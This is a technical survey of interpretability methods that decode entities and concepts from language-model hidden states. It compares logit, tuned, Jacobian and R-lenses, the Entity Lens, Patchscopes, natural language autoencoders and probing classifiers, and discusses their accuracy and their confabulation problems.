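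Averaging assumes that a direction has roughly the same effect in most texts. In the toy model this holds exactly, because the later layers apply the same quarter turn everywhere. If they turned the state clockwise in half of all texts and anticlockwise in the other half, the two matrices would cancel and J would be zero. Real models are presumably somewhere in between. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, which averages separately over eight clusters of similar hidden states and then gives less weight to the clusters with incoherent readouts. Its weights depend on labelled examples of intermediate steps, which the original lens doesn't need.

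Each prompt requires one forward pass, plus a backward pass for each number in the hidden state. For Phi-2, 1,000 prompts would require 2.56 million backward passes, though a program can process many at once. Far fewer prompts may be enough. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, reports that ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in its own tests. Nanda's team used 25 prompts for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. With four prompts, the computation took about an hour on eight H200 processors for a 397-billion-parameter model.

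### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts with an unstated intermediate step and, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step. This makes it a poor tool for finding bridge entities, since a researcher looking for Japan would see "Tokyo" and might conclude that the model never identified the country.

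Hugging Face's article compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At first, the logit lens mostly shows words that could continue the sentence, such as "been" and "not". "Spider" appears among its top eight tokens only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is a single example, but it illustrates that the logit lens shows possible next words while the Jacobian lens shows what the sentence is about.

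Nanda attributes the Jacobian's advantage over the tuned lens to its use of derivatives rather than regression. When a model represents basketball, its later layers usually compute related things, and a map fitted by regression learns to predict those as well. The Jacobian measures only what would change if the representation of basketball were very slightly stronger, which is too small a change to set off further processing.

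This is plausible, but a theorem in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can't be the whole explanation. Let f(h) be the average of the final hidden states at the current and later tokens. If the hidden states h follow a Gaussian distribution, then, under mild conditions,

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression of f(h) on h. So for Gaussian hidden states, a regression with the same target would produce the same matrix as the averaged Jacobian. Any difference between the two lenses must come from non-Gaussian hidden states or from different prediction targets.

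There is good evidence that a lens's performance depends on which tokens it targets. The tuned lens targets the next token, while the Jacobian lens also targets all later ones. Nanda notes that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted their lens to a single position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens on their tests, so most of the gain came from including later tokens. Fitting a regression to later tokens would help show how much of the advantage comes from using derivatives.

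Later tokens matter especially for entities. Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where "basketball" is unlikely to come directly after "Jordan" but likely to come soon. Subject enrichment puts such facts into the hidden state at the name, so a lens that includes later tokens can show "basketball" there. But the lens still shows words the model might go on to write, and the model is usually unlikely to repeat a name it has just read. So at the end of "Eiffel tower", a projection is more likely to show "Paris" than the tower's name, whereas the task vector prompts the model for that name.

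### Where in the network the readouts work

*U-Space* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens works best in the middle of the network. It is less reliable in about the first third of the layers, so in a 32-layer model it would become useful at around layer 11. The last layers mostly represent the token the model is about to output. The logit lens tends to work only closer to the output.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure in early layers to two kinds of error. First, the rest of the network is not linear, so no single matrix can reproduce what it does. Second, real hidden states aren't Gaussian, so the averaged Jacobian differs from the best linear map. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output.

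The first of these can't be the main obstacle in every model, because another linear readout, introduced in *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026), does much better in early layers. The R-lens also uses one matrix per layer, but it treats parts of the model, such as the denominators in its rescaling steps, as constants when computing derivatives. This keeps errors from building up over many layers. On the sushi question, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, and the Jacobian lens only from layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens never ranks it in the top 1,000.

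The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models that Blank and colleagues tested, but it improved with model size. Their examples also don't establish whether an early readout is a step towards answering the question. "Japan" at layer 2 may be an association that the word "sushi" produces in any sentence.

Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of tokens contribute most to the average. They measured the "energy" of each pair, the squared size of its Jacobian, and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or to a nearby token, and mainly help predict the next word. The others involve a few tokens that affect many later ones or collect information from many earlier ones.

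They then rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs. To score each version, they counted the combinations of layer and token at which the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten:

| Pairs used to compute the lens | Average over six tasks | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| The 20% with the most energy | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| The 1% with the most energy | 16.5 | 13.3 |
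| Only pairs of a token with itself | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| All except pairs of a token with itself | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping the strongest 20% helps on average but not on two-step questions, the task most relevant to bridge entities. On those questions, removing each token's effect on its own prediction does not lower the score, while keeping only that effect lowers it considerably. This fits Nanda's point about later tokens. The evidence is preliminary because Yan and colleagues used one model and 200 examples for fitting, and they describe the work as unfinished.

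The Jacobian lens may not be worth using on every model. The LessWrong post *J-Lens* reports that the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the following five tokens. This is rather weak evidence against the method, because the post's author, a self-described beginner, did not test for unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2. Still, a researcher working with a small, old model should probably try the logit lens first.

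### What a first token reveals about a name

With these corrections, the output matrix still has one row per token. In the grid for the Paris landmark, the "E" that the logit lens gives at "iconic" could begin many names besides "Eiffel Tower".

The tokeniser limits what a projection can show. Nanda's team found that Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the Jacobian lens showed these tokens at ambiguous sentences. A model without such a token might represent the same idea, but the lens could at best show a fragment.

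Rohweder and colleagues document how much trouble this causes for names. Their type-specific entity lens ranks single tokens by how readily the model would produce them when talking about an entity of a known type, such as a country or a person. The Entity Lens of Morand and colleagues is a different method, which writes out the entity's name.

To build it, they choose reference entities of that type and put each into the prompt "[name] is known for". For each reference i, they compute the Jacobian Jᵢ from the hidden state sᵢ at the last token of its name to the final state at the end of the prompt. They then apply these Jacobians to the hidden state s of the entity they want to study, in one of two ways:

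plain version = average over i of Jᵢs

contrastive version = average over i of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The output matrix turns either result into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. The contrastive version removes what the entity has in common with the references. For Russia, with Spain and Italy as references, this should rank "Europe" lower and words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" higher.

The contrastive version's result also depends on the choice of references. For 61 native speakers of French, Rohweder and colleagues found that it gave the token "French" a median rank of 47 with eight references who did not speak French, and 665 with eight who did, although the hidden states for the 61 people were the same. The plain version ranked the token 64th and 55th, respectively.

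They used the contrastive lens to find out why the affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues work for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, an open research model, such a map agrees with the model's own answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. For each of 28 relations, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's answer when given no information about the relation. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the maps' success. So a map seems to work best when the entity's hidden state already makes the answer prominent.

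The correlation holds when Rohweder and colleagues control for the number of different answers and for how common the answer tokens are, but finding it may not require a special lens. When they repeated the comparison on seven models, the ordinary logit lens predicted the maps' success better than either version of their own lens for GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, though it did much worse for OLMo (0.21).

The lens is also much less informative about individual facts than about relations. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens's ranking of an answer and the map's ranking was only 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to two problems with names.

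The first is that different names can start with the same token, as many university names do with "University". When asked which university a person had attended, OLMo began its answer with that word for 54 of 91 people. The lens's top five tokens did not include the right university for any of the 91. Parents are even harder to tell apart by first token, since 61% of the mothers' names and 58% of the fathers' names share their first token with another name in the same list.

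The second problem is that different entities can share part of a name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the last few tokens of a name often determine which entity the model represents.

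The Entity Lens solves the first problem because it can continue after "University", but it may hide the second. If it decodes the state at "Sobel" as "Barry Sobel", the output counts as a success under exact match even if the state encodes facts about the rabbi. The projection's loose associations are then more informative than a correct name. Applying both methods to the same state would reveal mismatches that neither shows alone.

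### Attempts to read more than one token

Future Lens (Pal et al., 2023) was an early attempt to decode several tokens from one hidden state. Its linear models could together spell a short name that the language model is about to write. They are less useful for a name that the language model has already read, or one that it uses without writing.

A more direct approach is to give each multi-token name its own vector and score it alongside the ordinary tokens. Adding the vectors of its tokens is not enough because, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out, "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same vector.

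Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions of the Jacobian lens. Their Template Lens constructs a vector for every entry in a predefined list of concepts. It can't return anything missing from the list, which is a serious limitation for names. Their Oracle Lens trains additional models to write a phrase for a hidden state and to reconstruct the state from the phrase. It needs no list, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates that preparing it for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 processor. The Template Lens takes 20 to 30 hours, plus up to $2,000 for using commercial models.

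The same paper proposes a cheaper method, the Concept Lens, which first looks for candidates and then scores them:

1. The Jacobian lens or R-lens ranks single tokens for the hidden state. For a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, "black" is in eighth place.
2. The model receives the prompt and one of these tokens, and completes it into possible concepts, such as "black hole".
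3. Each candidate goes into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then continues with an unrelated sentence about Paris. The hidden states at that sentence, minus their usual values, provide a vector for the candidate.
4. The candidates and the ordinary tokens are ranked by how closely their directions match the original hidden state, as seen through the lens.

On 2,400 prompts that only hint at a multi-token concept, the right concept reached the top ten in 37% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 55% with the R-lens, averaged over five models. The Template Lens figure was 22%, because its list of 38,400 concepts included only about a quarter of the answers. A prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a band of middle layers. This gives each method many chances, but a random ranking of the same candidates would have succeeded in less than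 0.1% of cases.

Most failures occur because the right concept is never proposed. With the Jacobian lens, the right concept was among the candidates for 30% to 56% of prompts, depending on the model. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. Rare names would probably be harder to find than familiar concepts, because the model has to guess them from a first token and the surrounding text.

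The candidates also depend heavily on the text. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 90% of cases without using the hidden state. Decoding with context has a similar problem, because the second run can take the answer from the sentence. The scoring step reduces the problem by comparing every candidate with the hidden state.

Such scoring could give the Entity Lens the confidence measure it lacks. Researchers could use beam search to generate several names from one hidden state, then score each against that state as the Concept Lens does. If "Carlo Mazzone" scored no better than "Roberto Mancini", they would know not to trust the decoded name. The scoring would have to be tested on names, starting with the CoNLL-2003 mentions, where the right answer is known.

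### The projections and the Entity Lens side by side

The requirements below assume that researchers already have the model. The layers for the Entity Lens come from Morand and colleagues' Phi-2 results.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Entity Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Single tokens | Single tokens | Single tokens | A name of any length |
| Trained part | None | An affine map per layer | None, but a computed matrix per layer | A task vector per layer |
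| Ranked alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with beam search |
| Preparation | None | Training on ordinary text | Many backward passes, once per model | Training on text with marked names |
| Cost of one readout | One matrix product | Two matrix products | Two matrix products | A run of the model that generates the whole name |
| Usable layers | Mostly late | All, as forecasts of the output | From about a third of the way up to shortly before the end | Best in the middle, worse at the end |
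| Main error | Wrong token where later layers change the encoding | Final answer in place of an intermediate step | Noise in early layers and fragments of names | Plausible name of the wrong entity |

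## Comparison with methods that describe a hidden state in free text

The Entity Lens can write a name of any length, but only a name. Other methods also give a hidden state to a language model, but have it generate a description, such as "American actor and rapper" for a state at "Will Smith". A description can distinguish people who share a name, which exact match can't do. For instance, "President from 1989 to 1993" would show which Bush a vector represents. But in a longer text, the decoding model can also add more details that the vector doesn't contain.

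### Decoding with a written prompt

Two methods from early 2024 need no training. One, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), patches a hidden state into a second prompt worded to bring out a particular kind of information. For example, the hidden state of a country can replace the state at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". The researcher also chooses the layer at which to patch and the model that runs the prompt. Several earlier readouts are special cases of this framework, including the logit lens, which is equivalent to patching into the last layer of the same model.

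To see how a model works out which entity a name refers to, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt that begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with Samsung and ends in "x". They ran Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, on a name alone and saved its last-token state after each of the first ten layers. They then patched each state in at "x", after the same layer, and let the model continue in the style of the examples. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the descriptions changed as follows:

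| After layer | Generated description, paraphrased | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One of the countries of the UK | Wales |
| 3 | A European country | Wales |
| 4 | A title for reigning queens and wives of kings | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 5 | A title for the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, marriage and humanitarian work | Diana |

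The descriptions at first cover only the last word of the name, then gradually more of it. The decoding run alone can't explain this, because it has more layers left to process a state from layer 1 than one from layer 6. If it were completing the name by itself, Diana should appear from the start. It may still have supplied the step from the title to Diana, since she is the most famous Princess of Wales. Testing an earlier holder of the title, such as Alexandra, would show whether the vector identifies the person.

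Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated this with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a collection of questions about entities. They scored each description by its word overlap with Wikipedia's short description of the entity. The overlap grew over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the least popular entities. The early rise agrees with the other evidence that models join the pieces of a name in early layers. But overlap is a loose measure, since "American actor" would score well for hundreds of people.

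The fall after layer 5 may be partly an artefact of the patching. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from a type of pasta to a hotel company and then, at layers 5 and 6, to the socialite. From layer 7 they described a "placeholder for a variable or concept". Patching at layer 7 leaves the states of the placeholder, the letter "x", unchanged in the layers below, and every token the model generates can attend to them. Morand and colleagues avoid this problem by inserting the vector at the input, so that no placeholder states remain.

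Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method with Llama 2 70B. They insert the hidden state at five placeholder positions after layer 3, whatever layer it came from, and prompt the model to summarise the "message". Because models tend to keep writing, they also score each generated token t(i) for how much it depends on the vector:

relevance of t(i) = p(t(i) | prompt, earlier tokens, hidden state) − p(t(i) | prompt, earlier tokens)

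Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the vector represents only the mountain, the words about tourism should score low, because the model would have written them after "Mount Everest" even without the vector. The score is harder to use within a name. Once the model has written "Mount", "Everest" is likely even without the vector, so it could score low even though the vector identifies the mountain.

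In the main quantitative test, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object in a text game, such as open or closed. Chen and colleagues report 60% to 80% accuracy, depending on the layer, which is modest given that guessing would be right about half the time.

### Why untrained decoders go wrong

As with the Entity Lens, a frozen model may not correctly process a middle-layer state that replaces a word's embedding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried this with unmodified copies of their models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and the copies produced nonsensical descriptions. Morand and colleagues got much better results inserting the state at the same point, but they trained a prompt for each layer and needed the model to produce only a name. Patching the state into the layer it came from avoids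 the mismatch but has the placeholder problem. Inserting it after layer 3 is a compromise that relies on the layers sharing a representation, which Chen and colleagues assume.

The length of the inserted vector also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale it to be much longer than a normal embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process it. Rescaling would be easy to test on the Entity Lens, whose accuracy falls for states from the last layers.

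Even when the model can process the vector, its associations may override the information in it. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran models on sentences like "Here is a purple broccoli" and patched the state at "broccoli" into "The color of x is green or purple?" For objects whose usual colour the model strongly prefers, the answer matched the sentence in only 23% to 48% of cases across four models, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy was about 19% lower on average than for objects without such a preference.

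To correct this, Gong and colleagues run the prompt a second time with the ordinary word in place of the patched state, and subtract some of the resulting scores:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the hidden state − α × score with the ordinary word

The correction lowers the score of "green" if the ordinary word "broccoli" already makes "green" likely. It raised accuracy on colours to between 49% and 73%. However, the right answer in these tests was always the one the model disfavoured, so any method that penalises the usual answer would score well. A fair test would include sentences about green broccoli and check that the corrected answer stays "green".

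Gong and colleagues tested attributes rather than names, but the same bias could explain some of Phi-2's wrong names. "Alba Berlin" may have become "Berlin" because the city is much better known than the club. A similar correction for the Entity Lens would be to run the task vector with an average hidden state and subtract the scores of the names it produces by default.

### Verbalisers that answer questions

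Training can make the decoder better at processing unfamiliar vectors. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about hidden states, using training answers based on a known instruction. In one example, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The decoder receives hidden states from the conversation that follows, along with a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it is trained to mention paradoxes and quantum mechanics in its answer.

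Karvonen, Chua and colleagues call such models Activation Oracles. They added classification tasks to the training and also trained the model to reproduce the text around a hidden state, which improved its answers to other questions. An oracle could help with entities the text does not name, because a researcher could ask it directly whom "her" refers to.

The question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. In a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Asking which king a text mentions presupposes that it mentions one, and a language model can always name a famous king, even if the text mentions none. Using a task vector likewise assumes that there is a name to recover.

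### Training without known answers

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor labels for what a hidden state contains. They consist of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

1. The verbaliser V receives a hidden state h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and generates a text d, usually four or five short passages.
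2. The reconstructor R receives only d. It runs the first layers of the model, up to the layer h came from, and applies a trained affine map to produce a vector R(d).
3. The distance between R(d) and h serves as the error for training both models.

The loss is the average squared distance, which the researchers convert to a fraction of variance explained (FVE):

loss = average of ‖h − R(d)‖²

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

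Here h̄ is the average hidden state. An autoencoder that always returned h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It generates several texts for the same hidden state, and training makes the texts that give smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the original texts. This step alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries.

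A method could reach an FVE of 0.7 and still fail to recover most names. The hidden state at "Mancini" also reflects the language, topic and sentence structure, and the part that distinguishes Mancini from Mazzone may account for very little of the variance. A text that identifies Italian football but names the wrong man could then give nearly as good a reconstruction as one that names the right man.

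### Invented names in true descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found roughly this pattern. For texts with known content, they extracted the claims in the verbaliser's output and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. Claims about the theme, such as that a text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific details. The verbaliser might name a king whom a text about a dynasty does not mention. In one case it referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of that dynasty, although the text did not include this source.

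The initial summaries may contribute to such confabulation. Claude could see the text and quote from it when writing them, but the verbaliser has to imitate them from a single vector. It therefore learns to write specific names even when the vector contains only the theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a verbaliser's claim can be trusted. They ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims recurred at more tokens than false ones. Recurrence is a useful filter, but errors at neighbouring tokens aren't independent, because the verbaliser could name the same famous but wrong king each time if the theme stays the same.

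Deleting an individual true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were noisy within single texts, so reconstruction can't reliably show whether a single name is correct. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although one would expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more.

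All these checks compare the description with the text, not with what the model represents. The hidden state could represent a king the text never mentions, since early layers add many associations to an entity's last token. The sentence "the text mentions this king" would then be false, even though the name was decoded correctly. For the same reason, a judge could mark "Eiffel Tower" as unsupported at the word "landmark", even if the model had identified the tower.

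### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, September 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, rather than staying flat, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Their confabulation index combines unsupported claims with writing defects, which also increased in the original study, and two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. But the share of unsupported claims also rose when measured separately.

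In one of their examples, the text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser's output gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then his last name as "Scott Gellell" and his full name as "Tracy Ellzell". The output correctly reflected that the text was revealing someone's real name. The invented surnames also resemble the end of "Grizzell", like the scrambled spellings that Phi-2 produced. Such false names could help the reconstructor by passing on pieces of the spelling.

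This would explain how descriptions can become more informative and less accurate at the same time. Lek and colleagues had a separate language model use the descriptions to answer questions about the original text. They then swapped in the description of a very similar text with a different answer, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The correct description's advantage over the swapped one grew during training, even as more of its claims were unsupported.

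Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. Under squared error, the best reconstruction depends only on the average of the hidden states that fit a description. Suppose a hidden state can point north, south, east or west with equal probability. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero, as all four did, so the description receives no reward.

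Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" now helps, because it rules out north. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well its text supports this denoising across a range of noise levels.

| Model and training | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Accuracy of answers based on the description |
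|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original loss | 84% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 72% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B, original loss | 78% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 61% | 84% |
| Apertus 8B, original loss | 81% | 78% |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 73% | 78% |

Flow-NLA reduces confabulation without losing useful information, but most claims remain unsupported. For the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims are unsupported. These figures include plausible claims that the text neither states nor implies, so they overstate how often a description is plainly false.

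The starting point of training may affect how plausible the text is more than the loss does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers initialised an autoencoder to make implausible claims. It reached an FVE of 0.68, and a language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible. The standard version reached 0.70, with 7.6% of its claims judged plausible. Two verbalisers can therefore allow almost equally good reconstructions while differing greatly in how plausible their texts are. Nobody had checked the judge's reliability, so the comparison is more informative than the exact percentages.

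A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps, then added a reward for another 50 steps from Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the claims against the text and several possible continuations. This substantially improved accuracy. Most other measures did not get noticeably worse, although the verbaliser became less sensitive to concepts artificially added to the hidden states.

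When Bazzani and Mossing applied such supervision throughout training, the verbaliser became vague. One text was an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard verbaliser's description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one's mentioned only a "likely university setting". Both recovered the theme but not Cornell. A verbaliser can avoid wrong names by giving none, so judging it by accuracy alone could make it look better as it becomes useless for decoding entities.

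Rewarding descriptions for agreeing with the text could also conceal the model's own associations or mistakes. If a model confuses Barry Sobel with the rabbi Henry Sobel, a faithful description of its hidden state should mention the rabbi, but the judge would penalise this as an error. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text could bias descriptions away from what is available in the hidden state alone.

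Bazzani and Mossing also found that, on six models trained to keep a secret word, a verbaliser trained only on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given a state from an earlier layer. Unfamiliar layers are thus less of an obstacle for a trained verbaliser than for an untrained copy. Giving the verbaliser states from 28 layers at once also helped. A name missing from the description of one layer may still appear in the description of another.

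### Identification without explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction does not show that a description correctly says what a hidden state does, because the description only has to pick out the right state. They argue that better training on the same objective can't solve this problem.

One example is a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier experiments showed that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates why Texas matters for the answer. If a reconstructor recovered only the reference to Texas from each description, both would receive the same score. A false account of the state's role could also score well if its wording led to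 a vector close to the original.

Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. They argue that if reconstruction rewarded truth, false claims should hurt a description equally whether or not they were related to the text. Instead, related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if only closeness to the text mattered.

The argument is right about what reconstruction guarantees, but it is a weaker objection to decoding entities than to explaining behaviour, because either description of Texas would satisfy someone who wants to know which entity a vector represents. The greater problem for names is that a text can identify a hidden state without identifying the entity. For example, "Ellzell" may help a reconstructor find the vector for "Grizzell", but it would mislead a human reader about who the man is.

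Other evidence can support what a description implies about the model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions by editing them and using the result to change the model's output. Such interventions test more than reconstruction does, and so does checking whether a verbaliser merely recovers the input.

### Choosing between a name and a description

The Entity Lens is easy to evaluate by exact match, but it decodes every vector into a name, even vectors from ordinary words. A verbaliser can instead produce text about other content in a hidden state, such as a list of music genres or the approaching end of a sentence. When an entity's identity is uncertain, the text can be less specific, for example describing an Italian football manager without naming one.

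The published error rates do not show which approach recovers names better. Morand and colleagues tested the last-token states of known names, while Lek and colleagues counted every checkable claim about a text. They asked the separate model whether a particular name occurs in the text, among other questions, but the averages above combine those results with results for questions about grammar, sentiment and topic.

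A direct comparison would run both methods on the same hidden states from CoNLL-2003. Researchers would have to count how often a description contains the original mention and how many other names it contains, since a description with more names has more chances to include the right one. They could also include hidden states from words that aren't part of a name and measure how often each method produces a name anyway.

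The Entity Lens takes less compute than an autoencoder because it needs only one trained vector per layer and generates a few tokens for each hidden state. An autoencoder requires training two large models and generates about 500 tokens for each state. For Gemma 3 27B, the autoencoder's reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

A reconstructor might also help score candidate names from the Entity Lens, instead of the Concept Lens's scoring step. Researchers could give it descriptions that differ only in the name, then compare the vectors it produces with the original hidden state. Since the reconstructor was unreliable on individual claims, they would first need to test it on cases where they already know the correct name.

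## Comparison with probing classifiers

A probe is a small model trained to predict one chosen property from a hidden state. Researchers can use probes to test whether a hidden state reflects that an entity is a person, where it is located, or whether the language model knows anything about it. The Entity Lens can't answer such questions directly because it returns only a name. However, researchers who use a probe must choose the property and its possible values in advance, and a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned in its own training.

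### What a linear probe can show

The most common probe is linear. From a hidden state h it computes a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per label, and b has one number per label. Training adjusts both on hidden states with known labels, while the language model stays frozen. A probe that sorts Phi-2's hidden states into the four classes of CoNLL-2003 needs only 4 × 2,560 + 4 = 10,244 parameters. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe outputs a single number, w · h + b. To predict whether two mentions refer to the same entity, researchers can join their vectors into one and use the labels "yes" and "no".

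*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) applied linear probes to the smallest GPT-2 model. They chose the right entity type out of 18 in 87.8% of cases, compared with 15.9% for always choosing the most common type. In judging whether two mentions corefer, they were right in 81.2% of cases, barely more than the 78.3% for always giving the more common answer. A linear probe can't check whether the two mentions' vectors match, because it adds up a separate contribution from each. A probe with an extra layer can make that check, and it reached 87.1%, so the linear result doesn't show that GPT-2 fails to link mentions.

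A probe's labels could also be entities, but this scales badly. For Phi-2, a probe that chooses between the 7,820 entities in the training data of Morand and colleagues would need about 20 million parameters. Unlike the Entity Lens, which does not choose from a fixed list, the probe could never return an entity outside those 7,820.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can succeed because the hidden states contain the property or because the probe has memorised which label goes with which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise with a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For entity types, "Paris" might always be labelled a person and "Mandelbrot" an organisation. Because the labels are random, the hidden states should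 not encode them, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, on an older language model called ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
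| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode there.

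*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word only one label, so "love" is never both a noun and a verb. A probe's best strategy is then to memorise every label, which makes the control unlike real language. For entities, the objection matters most with ambiguous names. A control task can't show whether a probe recognises that "Washington" refers to a man in one sentence and a state in another. Researchers would have to test that separately, on ambiguous names and on names absent from the probe's training data.

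*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of effort to reach their accuracy. Unlike selectivity, it doesn't require researchers to tune the probe first.

### A whole language model as the probe

The same worry applies to name decoding, but a control task would mostly fail to detect it. Suppose researchers paired each of the 7,820 training entities with a random name, so that the correct output for "Eiffel tower" was "Mandelbrot". The task vector is too small to store these pairs, so decoding would look highly selective. But the decoder's knowledge of names comes from the language model's original training, and that knowledge helps only with real names.

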